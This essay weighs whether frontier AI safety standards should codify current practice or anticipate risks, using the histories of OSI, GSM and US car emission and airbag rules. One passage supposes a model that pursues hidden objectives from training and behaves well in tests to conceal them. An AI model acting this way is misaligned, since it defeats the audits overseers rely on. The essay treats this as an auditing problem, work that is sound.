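# Codifying existing practice versus anticipating risks in frontier AI safety standards

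## What a safety standard is and when it can be written

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Standards set the width of railway track, the dimensions of shipping containers and how laboratories measure a wall's sound insulation. Researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to write safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Carmakers have long had a safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, but frontier AI still has no equivalent, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a model is safe.

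A safety standard can codify what the leading companies already do, or it can require protection against risks that current practice does not yet handle. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early call for frontier AI standards, did some of both. It proposed that developers assess models for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, base deployment decisions on the assessed risk and monitor models after release. It also gave examples of stricter standards, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations, and conceded that these practices were "nascent" and needed more work. Its reason for not waiting was that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, before anyone has thought to look for them.

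### What makes anyone follow a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. ISO and IEC are standards bodies, organisations that issue standards through a formal consensus procedure. The procedure is slow. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. Its case study is bias in language models rather than catastrophic risk, but its findings about how standards bodies work apply to both. It also found that faster groups, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, now produce guidance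 that often functions like a standard without having gone through the formal procedure.

Standards are voluntary in themselves, so a company needs some other reason to follow them. A legislature can provide one by referring to a standard in a statute, which makes the standard mandatory or nearly so. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow the European standards written to support the Act will be presumed to comply with it. They can comply in some other way, but then they have to show that they do.

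Certification is a softer route, in which an outside firm checks a company against a standard and issues a certificate that the company can show to customers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards, treats certification as one way to demonstrate that something meets specified requirements, alongside audit, inspection and testing. Some AI companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certifying a model is harder because models change constantly, so the certificate may soon lose its value. Several experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought it might make more sense to certify the organisation.

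Buyers and courts can also give a standard force. In some industries a few dominant buyers demand certificates and their suppliers comply, but AI models go to customers in every sector, and no single customer has that leverage. A court hearing a negligence claim may treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care required, but it can also require more than the standard does. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, the court held a tug company liable for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios either, but the court did not accept that as a defence.

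### Why companies adopt some standards more readily than others

An interoperability standard lets products work together, and companies often adopt one out of self-interest. For example, a railway loses traffic if other companies' trains can't run on its track. An externality standard limits harm to others, such as pollution, and companies usually adopt one only under outside pressure. Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, use game theory to explain the difference. Interoperability is a coordination problem, in which each party wants to do whatever the others are doing. Harm to others is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does best by leaving the effort to the rest, although all of them would gain if everyone made it.

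Made-up numbers can illustrate the dilemma. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two rival AI companies 3 to adopt, and each adoption is worth 2 to both companies because it reduces the chance of a disaster that would discredit them both. If both adopt it, each gains 4 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 1. But whatever its rival does, a company that drops the safeguard saves 3 and loses only 2, so neither adopts it and both gain nothing. These figures leave out the public, which would bear most of the harm. Including the public makes the safeguard more worthwhile for society but doesn't change the companies' own costs and benefits.

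De Vries (1998) observed in *The Classification of Standards* that companies often have no choice about safety and environmental standards, because governments require them, whereas compatibility standards are commonly a commercial decision. AI models have comparatively little need to fit together, unlike railway track, so companies have little commercial reason to take part in standardization. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the standards bodies, because they had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn the procedures. Some of the older technology companies were well represented, with well-paid staff who did little else.

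A company that expects to have to follow a safety standard has an interest in one that matches what it already does. It also knows better than most outsiders what is practical. Companies will therefore tend to support a draft that codifies current practice whether or not that practice is good enough, so their agreement is only weak evidence that it is.

### Before or after the practice exists

A retrospective standard codifies practices or technology already in use. An anticipatory standard is written before the technology or practice it describes exists or is widely used. De Vries places concurrent standards between the two, for problems that a committee solves as they arise. De Vries also notes that a committee writing a retrospective standard can often choose among existing solutions, while one writing an anticipatory standard frequently has to design the solution. The formal standards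 bodies took up anticipatory work in the late 1980s to keep pace with computing. According to Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, they hoped that standards would act as "change agents" and guide the market.

Research on innovation gives reasons for caution about standardising early. *The Role of Standardisation in Support of Emerging Technologies in the UK* (Brown, Knee and Blind, 2022), which reviewed that research for the British government, reports that pressure to settle on one technology too soon raises the risk of choosing an inferior one, and that an established standard tends to encourage small improvements at the expense of radical ones. The review still judges that standards do innovation more good than harm, provided that the process is open and patents do not block access to the result. The people consulted for it saw no single best time to standardise,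 because the timing depends on the technology and on what the standard is for. Waiting another two years for a better design could do far more harm if the standard is meant to prevent a disaster than if it specifies a plug.

A standard can regulate what people do or the result they produce. An outcome requirement specifies a property the product must have and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. In De Vries's example of a wall between two houses, a standard might state how much sound the wall must block. A process requirement obliges someone to carry out certain steps, whatever the result, such as measuring the noise in every finished house and recording it. De Vries also describes standards that prescribe the solution itself, such as sand-lime brick 22 centimetres thick. An outcome or process requirement is testable if a repeatable procedure can show whether someone has met it. The wall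 requirement is testable only once people have worked out and agreed on how to measure soundproofing.

In AI such methods are often missing. NIST, the US government's standards institute, favours standards that focus on outcomes, because they leave companies free to choose the means. But its 2024 plan for AI standards notes that process-oriented frameworks are especially important while metrics for judging outcomes do not exist. Better drafting can solve some of this problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses the example of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy. An auditor can learn almost nothing from a requirement to "adequately protect" them. The paper recommends naming the controls, such as encryption and restricted access, and giving them measurable properties. For monitoring systems, it suggests stating how quickly they must detect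 an intrusion and how many false alarms they may raise.

### Two sample clauses

Many frontier AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for finding and managing severe risks from their most capable models. The frameworks vary in content and quality, but they commonly include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a standard could build on. A draft standard might contain one clause that reads "run the dangerous-capability tests that leading companies already run" and another that reads "show that the model has no hidden objectives".

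The testing clause is a retrospective process requirement. A typical test might examine whether a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Once the drafters have listed the tests, an auditor could ask for the records, check that the company ran each test on the version it released, and repeat a sample of the tests to check the scores. The auditor would need to see a lot that companies keep private; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of such an audit. With that access, the auditor could determine whether the company complied, but would have no reason under this clause to ask whether the tests are any good. NIST thought in 2024 that some testing methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, might need further work before anyone could standardise them.

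The hidden-objectives clause is an anticipatory outcome requirement. A hidden objective is a goal that a model has picked up in training and pursues while appearing to pursue another. An auditor could confirm that the company had looked for one, and could repeat the search. But a search may find nothing either because the model has no hidden objective or because the search was too weak, and a model that was concealing an objective would also be expected to behave well in tests.

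Inspecting the model's internal workings, as interpretability research tries to do, might get round this. NIST put interpretability in the least ready of its three tiers of topics for standardisation, where significant foundational research remains. The 2025 edition of its plan, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* by Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025), made only minor editorial changes, so the ranking doesn't reflect research since mid-2024. A more recent paper, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), argues that the field should start on common guidelines now. It answers the objection that the field is too young by arguing that early drafts bring disagreements into the open, and that after a long delay the research may be too vast and varied to organise. This is a fair argument for starting work on guidelines, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to pass or fail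 a model today.

The testing clause risks entrenching weak practice. As de Vries puts it, standardisation freezes a solution until someone revises or withdraws the standard. If the standard's tests are shallow, a company can earn its certificate by running only those, and a rival that pays for better tests gets no extra credit. The pace of AI makes this worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that capabilities shift significantly every few months, so a list of tests that took 18 months to agree could be out of date on publication. Drafters can avoid the problem by referring to "best practices" in general terms, but the same paper points out that such wording gives auditors little guidance.

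That leads towards the opposite error of writing untestable requirements, such as the hidden-objectives clause. NIST warns that a standard which tries to get ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". A scrupulous developer would have to admit that it cannot comply with this clause, while a careless one could submit a confident report. Two auditors might disagree about that report and have no agreed way to settle the matter. If one of them issued a certificate anyway, the public would be worse informed than without the standard.

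Roberts and Ziosi want formal standards bodies to keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to faster partners, such as industry consortia and government institutes. This would keep many untestable clauses out of formal standards, but the partners would still have to decide what to require for risks that nobody yet handles well.

### Anticipating a risk without demanding the impossible

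A standard can address a future risk without requiring a property that nobody can yet achieve or demonstrate. In August 2024 NIST issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which covers encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Nobody had yet built a quantum computer powerful enough to break the methods then in use, but the new defences already existed, and cryptographers had spent years attacking and checking them in public. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, on an ordinary computer.

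The hidden-objectives clause could move some way in this direction by instead requiring a company to plant a known objective in a copy of its model, give the copy to testers who do not know the objective, and report how often they find it. An auditor could check compliance. The result would measure how good the search is, but it would not show that the released model has no hidden objectives, since an objective that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one. Cryptographers also had an advantage that AI auditors mostly lack, because anyone with a computer could attack the candidate methods, while outsiders need the developer's permission to examine the inside of a closed frontier model.

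## Internet protocols: standards written before the technology

For much of the twentieth century, standards bodies mostly reduced variety. When manufacturers had produced screws in too many sizes, a committee chose which ones to keep. Ho and O'Sullivan, in *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation*, trace a change to the 1980s, when standards bodies became interested in writing standards early in a technology's life so that computers from different makers could work together. According to Byrne and Golder, the bodies also hoped to stop the market from accepting a poor product as the standard just because it was early and popular.

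Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which ISO began in 1977, was an early and very large attempt to write standards before the technology. Its designers wanted a complete set of standards that would let any computer exchange data with any other. It lost to TCP/IP, the communication protocols that the internet runs on. People often cite OSI as a warning against this approach, but it had other problems too. Companies also have their own reasons to want interoperability standards like OSI, so its lessons need some adjustment before they apply to safety.

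### How the committees built OSI

OSI grew out of a dispute over packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks, called packets, and sends them separately. As the historian Andrew Russell recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), an international group of researchers wanted each packet to travel independently, as a "datagram". IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated a telephone call by setting up a connection first. In 1975 the researchers submitted a datagram protocol to the CCITT, the international body for telephone standards. Its engineers rejected it as too risky and untested, and a year later the CCITT published a virtual-circuit standard. Asking for proof was reasonable, but it also suited the monopolies, whose business the datagram threatened.

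Vint Cerf, who had chaired the researchers' group, gave up on international standards and went to ARPA, the US military's research agency, to work on what became TCP/IP. Many of the others took their case to ISO. The chairman of ISO's new committee, the database expert Charles Bachman, divided the work of a network into seven layers, each providing a service to the one above. The first layer is the physical medium, such as copper cable. The fourth carries data between the two communicating computers, and the seventh holds applications such as email. This "reference model" let separate committees work on separate layers, but they still had to write the protocols for each layer, and every proposal went through four stages before becoming an international standard.

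Jerry Foley, who chaired the US committee for about 12 years, told Severance in the 1997 interview *OSI Retrospect and Prospect* that the committee alone had more than 140 members, and that an ISO group was meeting somewhere in the world in more than 40 weeks of the year. Most balloting was done by post. Delegates argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply", according to Russell, and one of them recalled that IBM, which had its own network products to protect, "played them like a violin". The committee never settled the original dispute between datagrams and virtual circuits. It included both, which made OSI bigger and more complicated.

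By the time ISO published the reference model in 1984, most large computer companies and many governments supported OSI. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI products starting in August 1990. *GOSIP*, an industry report from the period, described the order as "forcing TCP/IP into retirement", but predicted that OSI and TCP/IP would coexist for a while because so many agencies already used TCP/IP.

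NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) required federal agencies to buy OSI products, but they could keep buying other protocols alongside OSI "for the indefinite future", and the head of an agency could waive the requirement if it would harm the agency's mission or cost too much. It described OSI products as ones that "are or soon will be available". NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement and let agencies choose other open standards, including the internet's.

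### TCP/IP and working code

TCP/IP also began on paper, in a design Cerf and Robert Kahn published in 1974. But they could then develop it within a small community of ARPA contractors, without having to satisfy the rest of the industry. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including a version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Both sides therefore had a government mandate, but ARPA required software that already existed, on a network people were already using.

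In *Untold Internet* (2015), the internet pioneer Lawrence Landweber attributes the internet protocols' victory over OSI to continuous testing of prototype code and steady American funding. He adds that some OSI standards were never fully implemented. Landweber was on the winning side, but the internet's engineers did make testing a principle. *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) takes its title from a slogan that one of them, David Clark, coined in 1992.

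The rules of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards, still reflect the slogan. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of those rules, requires at least two independent implementations that work together, with widespread use, before a specification can become a full Internet Standard. The specification must also have no unused features that make it much harder to implement, a condition that OSI, with its double set of options, might well have failed. However, a specification can usually become a "Proposed Standard" without any implementation, and Housley observed in an earlier revision of the rules that the vast majority of Proposed Standards never advance further. So the IETF does publish anticipatory standards, but it labels them as provisional and expects to change them with experience.

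TCP/IP's designers had not anticipated some limits on addressing and routing, and the protocol's success made these weaknesses hard to fix. In July 1992 several of the internet's leaders suggested considering OSI protocols as a remedy, and the assembled engineers protested loudly and replaced the leaders. The IETF defined its own successor, IPv6, in 1996. Seventeen years later IPv6 carried about 1 per cent of internet traffic, though its share has grown a great deal since. Such lock-in can make a proven standard as hard to replace as one based on a bad guess, because changing costs money and an operator gains little from it until others change too.

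### How much of the failure was timing

TCP/IP was free, while companies had to buy OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. An IBM engineer told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate, but expensive, and asked which of the two a company's head of computing would choose. OSI also threatened the computer makers' own proprietary networks, which Foley thought was the main barrier because it kept them from fully supporting OSI in their products. Foley thought people overemphasise OSI's lateness, since a group of manufacturers had demonstrated full OSI systems in 1984, before the internet became dominant.

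Russell mostly blames OSI's openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, including companies that would gain from delay, and the formal rules gave the committee no quick way to overrule them. TCP/IP's designers had an easier task. According to a summary of Russell's later book, quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026), they had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department.

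Timing probably made these problems worse. A committee that could study several working OSI networks might have dropped one of the two connection methods. But inexperience can't fully explain the deadlock, because packet-switched networks had been running since 1969 and many delegates had helped build them. The delegates disagreed partly because their employers stood to gain from different answers, and more testing would not have changed that. The size of the design also mattered, since OSI tried to cover everything from the cable to the email program. Ho and O'Sullivan, drawing on work by the standards researcher Mostafa Sherif, advise that an anticipatory standard should offer a minimum set of features, because a committee that doesn't yet know what users need will tend to add irrelevant detail.

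The ISO/IEC data dictionary standard is a useful comparison because it failed but is little known. A data dictionary is a catalogue of what information an organisation holds and how it is structured. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information Resource Dictionary System (IRDS) framework* (1990) set out a general design for such catalogues and left other standards to fill in the parts. Byrne and Golder compared it with the OSI reference model because both were anticipatory frameworks that formal bodies produced at about the same time.

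*A longitudinal study of the diffusion of the ISO/IEC information resource dictionary* (Byrne, 2001) followed the standard over eleven years. The standard started with no existing users to attract others, and the consensus procedure was slow. Meanwhile, programmers adopted object-oriented methods and middleware (software that passes data between other programs). Companies came to prefer data-exchange tools to a central catalogue, so the committee had standardised a solution that the market was abandoning.

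This is better evidence of a timing problem than OSI is, but it is a single case, and either slowness or the lack of users alone may have been enough to make the standard fail. ISO still lists the framework as a confirmed international standard, so official status can be a poor guide to whether a standard is used.

### What survived of OSI, and the success of GSM

Parts of OSI succeeded. Engineers still use its seven-layer model to describe networks. Foley also pointed to OSI's directory services, which survive in simpler form as LDAP, a common way for organisations to look up users and their details. The directory work included a framework for the public-key certificates that websites still use to prove their identity to browsers. People could use these pieces without adopting the rest of OSI. Russell adds that the project trained a generation of network engineers, some of whom later started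 companies.

GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, succeeded as a whole. In 1982 the Dutch and Nordic telephone authorities proposed a common system for a newly available band of radio frequencies. Thomas Haug, who chaired the project, recalls in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that many people doubted it was realistic. The project belonged to a conference of 26 countries that rarely agreed unanimously and often followed the conference's standards poorly.

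The group tested the rival radio technologies before choosing one. *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007) describes field trials of several prototypes in Paris in December 1986 and January 1987. France and Germany had commissioned four of the prototypes. Haug's criteria included voice quality, efficient use of the radio spectrum, cost, and whether a hand-held phone would be practical. At a meeting in Madeira that February, 13 delegations favoured a narrowband system, while the French and German delegations favoured a wideband one. Ministers accepted the narrowband system in May. Engineers then spent three years writing the 6,000 pages of specifications that the first networks needed.

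Alcatel promoted an existing technology that worked well but was to a significant extent proprietary. The majority rejected it, preferring to develop a design in committee. If they had codified the existing technology, one company might have gained a hold over the whole European market.

In September 1987, the operators also agreed to deploy GSM, with 15 signatories from 13 countries, according to GSMA's *Our history*. Ericsson's *All agreed* explains that their promise to use a common standard and have networks running in 1991 gave manufacturers a market to plan for. *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy* (Temple, 2007) adds that the prospect of using one phone across many countries made GSM a "must have" for business customers.

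The GSM standard was written before the network as a whole existed, but its most disputed component had already been through field trials. Ho and O'Sullivan class it as a mixture of an anticipatory standard and a "participatory" one, which is developed alongside the products and adjusted in response to market feedback.

As with OSI, timing only partly explains the outcome. Pelkmans's *The GSM standard* gives the central role to the coordination of public and private bodies. Dupuis credits the operators and says that the European Commission "did not help much", while GSMA's history credits a Commission initiative with the proposal to reserve the frequencies. GSM also had some luck, because French and German manufacturers had resisted the available analogue systems, which left the mobile market in both countries largely untapped when GSM arrived. OSI, by contrast, had to compete with a free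 network that was already growing.

### Choosing before or after a trial

Case histories can't show what would have happened if a committee had waited. *Standardization and experimentation* (Choi, 1996) approaches the question with a mathematical model of two users, two incompatible technologies and two periods. Nobody knows how good a technology is until someone has used it. The users can agree on one technology at the start, which makes them compatible at once but may commit them to the worse one. Or they can each try a different one in the first period, and one of them can switch afterwards.

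The second course often fails to produce a standard even when it should, because a user who switches bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. *Standardization and Experimentation*, a working paper by Choi (1994), uses *s* for the cost of switching and *Δ* for the benefit to each user of being compatible. A user will switch only if the other technology is better by at least *s* − *Δ*. Because both users gain from compatibility, switching is worthwhile for the two together if the other technology is better by at least *s* − 2*Δ*. For example, if switching costs 5, compatibility is worth 2 to each user, and the other technology is better by 2, the user would gain 4 at a cost of 5 and so does not switch. But the other user would have gained 2, so together they lose 1 by remaining incompatible.

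Users who foresee this deadlock have a reason to agree on a standard before they know enough. Choi concludes that they standardise early more often than is best for them jointly. Early standards also tend to look better than they were, because nobody finds out how good the untried technology would have been. Waiting becomes more attractive as switching gets easier, as users give more weight to the future, and as the technologies become riskier and less alike.

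Committing early can still be the right choice. Sony and Philips developed the compact disc together, which guaranteed a common format, but their later rival successors to the cassette were incompatible with each other. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld show in *Co-Opetition and Prelaunch in Standard-Setting for Developing Technologies* that committing to an unfinished technology, as with the compact disc, can be profitable when its value depends on how many people use it.

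In Choi's model, users have identical preferences and start with no stake in either technology. That was not true of OSI's delegates, nor would it be of AI companies that have already built their own safeguards.

### A simplified example

The following example uses made-up numbers and leaves out much of Choi's model. Suppose there are two methods of monitoring an AI model for dangerous behaviour. Each has an equal chance of being worth 10 or 4 over the long run, independently of the other. A committee that chooses now can only guess, so its choice is worth 7 on average. If companies try both methods first, the committee can choose one worth 10 unless both turn out to be worth 4, which happens a quarter of the time. Waiting is therefore worth ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5 on average.

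The difference is 1.5, so an early standard is worthwhile only if it brings more than 1.5 in benefits during the time the trial would have taken. For phones or computer networks, this interim benefit is compatibility, while for a safety standard it is the harm prevented in the meantime. If a disaster would do 100 in harm and the early standard lowers its chance during that time by one percentage point, the interim benefit is 1 and the committee should wait. If it lowers the chance by two points, the benefit is 2 and the committee should act now. For a disaster that would do 1,000 in harm, a reduction of a fifth of a point would be enough. These benefits depend on the standard actually reducing the risk. A standard that nobody can test may prevent nothing, and if it makes companies overconfident, the interim benefit could be negative.

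The companies would also receive only part of this benefit. Suppose the early standard prevents harm worth 3, a third of which would have fallen on the companies. They gain only 1 in the interim, so they would rather wait for the better method, although society as a whole should act now. Choi's users standardise too early because they want to be compatible, but companies may adopt a safety standard too late, or never, because most of the harm falls on others.

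Switching costs make waiting less valuable. Suppose half the companies try each method. Half the time, the methods differ in value and half the companies have to switch. If switching costs 2, the average cost per company is ¼ × 2 = 0.5, which reduces the value of waiting to 8. The early standard then needs an interim benefit of only 1.

That assumes the early standard is permanent. If the committee can revise it, companies whose method turns out to be worth 4 can switch to the untried one, which is worth 7 on average. After paying 2 to switch, they are 1 better off. This happens half the time, so the early standard is worth 7.5 and needs an interim benefit of only 0.5. If switching were free, the early standard would be worth 8.5 and waiting would gain nothing. Once switching costs 3 or more, companies gain nothing by moving to an untried method, so they are locked in. Gaynor and Bradner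 (2001), in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, recommend dividing a standard into modules and introducing it in stages, so that engineers can experiment with one part and replace it without affecting the others. For an AI safety standard, this might mean keeping the list of required tests separate from the rules on who runs them and who sees the results.

The example also assumes that a trial reveals which method is better. This is plausible for radio equipment, which engineers can drive around Paris and measure, but much less so for protection against rare disasters, because a weak method and a strong one may both go years without an accident. If the trial identifies the better method only three times out of four when the methods differ, waiting is worth 7.75, and an early standard needs an interim benefit of 0.75 to match that. If the trial is no better than a coin toss, waiting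 is worth 7, so there is no reason to wait.

Finally, a committee that waits for evidence depends on someone to run the trial. Choi's users experiment because they will use the technology anyway, but an AI company may not pay for a safeguard that mainly protects other people. If no company tries either method, the committee will still be guessing later, so any interim benefit is a reason to choose now.

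A regulator could instead require every company to choose either of the two methods and publish the results. Suppose this gives an interim benefit of 1 while the trial runs, and a single early standard would give 2. The required trial is then worth 8.5 + 1 = 9.5, and the early standard 7 + 2 = 9. The early standard would be worth more only if its interim benefit exceeded the trial's by more than 1.5.

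## American car rules: demanding technology that did not yet exist

A regulator that does not want to wait for a trial can issue a technology-forcing rule, which sets a level of performance that no available product meets and leaves companies to work out how to reach it. The United States imposed three such rules on its vehicle makers in the 1970s, covering exhaust fumes, crash protection and truck brakes. The exhaust rule put catalytic converters on most new cars within five years. Airbags took nearly two decades to become compulsory, and a court suspended the central part of the truck brake rule because the new brakes might have made the roads more dangerous.

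The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds to the usual definition the condition that an experiment or pilot must have shown that the technology is feasible, even if it is not ready for wide commercial use. European regulators were more cautious and required new emission controls only after those controls had succeeded on the American market.

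### The 1970 exhaust limits

In the 1950s a Los Angeles county supervisor wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers replied that any such requirement would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. The first federal laws, in 1965 and 1967, also tied emission limits to what was already feasible. This gave carmakers little reason to perfect a device, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay one, a case they settled.

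Congress changed course in December 1970, amending the Clean Air Act to require a 90 per cent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) from the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides from 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that this might mean asking industries to do what "seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy", as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso recount in *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007). The law let the companies choose the technology. In June 1971 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide cuts into limits in grams per mile, which it published together with the test procedure for measuring emissions.

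Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that the technology was not available. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest, and the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, must not have found the technology available. Five companies applied in spring 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all that May, and four sued.

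The evidence came from 500 test cars, only one of which had met both limits. None had run the 50,000 miles over which a car had to stay within them, so Ruckelshaus predicted a car's emissions at that distance by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to allow for wear. For Ford's cars he used a factor of about 0.8, which implied that they would get cleaner with age, while the Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles on Ruckelshaus's factor, well under the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 on the Academy's. General Motors had not tested the type of catalyst that the EPA preferred, so he calculated how a GM car without a catalyst would perform with one that had mostly been tried on Fords.

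In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the EPA could take into account technology that companies would finish developing before production began. But it distinguished "prediction" from "prophecy", and held that the EPA had to show that its prediction method was reliable to override test results. The EPA had not explained why Ford's cars would improve with age, or estimated how wrong its forecast might be.

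The court also weighed the harm of wrongly refusing a suspension against the harm of wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued for refusal because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them, but could not easily withdraw an unnecessary suspension. The judges thought that relaxing the limits late would also do harm. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cars with the new controls were likely to drive worse. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute, Ford would have spent the most and would be selling the less attractive cars. An extra year of the older limits would add little pollution, because 1974 models already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The court sent the case back and gave the EPA 60 days to decide again.

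Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but admitted he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to judge the EPA's statistics. He wanted courts to make agencies let other experts challenge their methods before making a decision, rather than have judges check the calculations afterwards.

Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year but set interim limits strict enough to anger Detroit's carmakers, as Time magazine reported. By March 1975 carmakers wanted another year's suspension, this time for 1977 models, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). In 1977 Congress postponed the limits and weakened the one for nitrogen oxides. The dates below come from the history by Lee and colleagues.

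| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 in 1981, and about 0.4 from 1994 |

Every deadline slipped by at least five years, and the one for nitrogen oxides by about eighteen. But most cars still needed new equipment to meet the interim limits. According to figures reproduced by the National Research Council, about 81 per cent of 1975 models had a catalyst that treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, compared with none the year before. Most 1981 models had a more advanced system, typically built around a "three-way" catalyst that also treated nitrogen oxides. Because lead ruins a catalyst, the EPA had helped by ordering fuel companies to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974, which carmakers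 could not have arranged on their own.

In *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, Gerard and Lave (2005) use the 1970 amendments to examine what such a rule needs to succeed. Gerard and Lave emphasise credibility in an earlier paper, which Lee and colleagues summarise. The EPA could grant only limited delays without an act of Congress, so carmakers could not just wear the agency down. Congress did grant several delays, but carmakers could not count on them and had to keep developing catalysts.

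The suspension process may also have helped. To get more time, a company had to present its test results, and the EPA also subpoenaed eight other carmakers and the catalyst suppliers. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, the historian Lee Vinsel treats the suspension hearings as a way regulators produced technical knowledge for themselves and the industry. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that catalysts would have developed more slowly if California had not been willing to impose its own tough limits.

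### Airbags and the crash-test dummy

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had similar ambitions for crash protection. Only 20 to 30 per cent of people wore lap belts around 1970, and at most 5 per cent wore both a lap and shoulder belt. NHTSA therefore wanted "passive" protection, which works without the occupant doing anything. After several postponements, its rule required full passive protection by August 1975. A car had to keep the forces on a dummy below set limits in several kinds of crash, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. Companies could use any device that achieved this, but they expected to need airbags.

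Carmakers argued that NHTSA could require only technology they could already install. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this argument. The Safety Act of 1966 required the agency to consider whether a standard was practicable, and Congress had explained that practicability included the industry's technological ability to meet the standard. That requirement would have been pointless if the agency could mandate only existing devices. A House committee had also refused the industry's request to tie the standards to its own pace of innovation. But the court held that the agency could not demand the impossible or drive a manufacturer out of business.

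The Act also required standards to be "stated in objective terms", and here the carmakers won. The court's test of objectivity has three parts:

1. Testers who exactly duplicate the conditions must get identical results.
2. A rational test procedure must be able to demonstrate decisively whether the product complies.
3. The readings of measuring instruments must settle the question, rather than anyone's opinion.

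This is stricter than mere testability, which might still leave some room for an assessor's judgement.

The dummy failed the test because its specification was too loose. The neck could be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and the construction of the chest and head also varied too much. A car could pass the company's crash test and an identical car could fail NHTSA's, even though both tests used dummies that met the specification. The company might then face heavy penalties.

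NHTSA took its specification for the test dummy from an existing Society of Automotive Engineers document. The society's subcommittee warned that the document was meant for research and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA claimed only that the dummy was the best available, not that it was fully objective. Its rule therefore anticipated future technology in what it required of cars but relied on an existing specification to test them, and that specification failed in court.

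NHTSA promised a better specification later, and said that in the meantime it would not penalise a company if two test results differed because of the dummies. The judges called this promise "illusory", because officials would have to decide what had caused the difference. They held that the agency could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. NHTSA had to write a proper specification and then give the industry a reasonable time to comply.

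Judge William Miller dissented from this part. He thought that "objective" should mean only measurable, and that NHTSA could require the industry to help develop the tests. The majority's definition would also strike down a sensible rule that the dummy must stay inside the car in a rollover, since an observer checks that by eye. Above all, Miller feared that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives. The majority had the better argument about fairness, because a carmaker can't design towards a target that changes with each dummy. But it did not settle whether a dummy that gave consistent readings would also be a good predictor of human injury.

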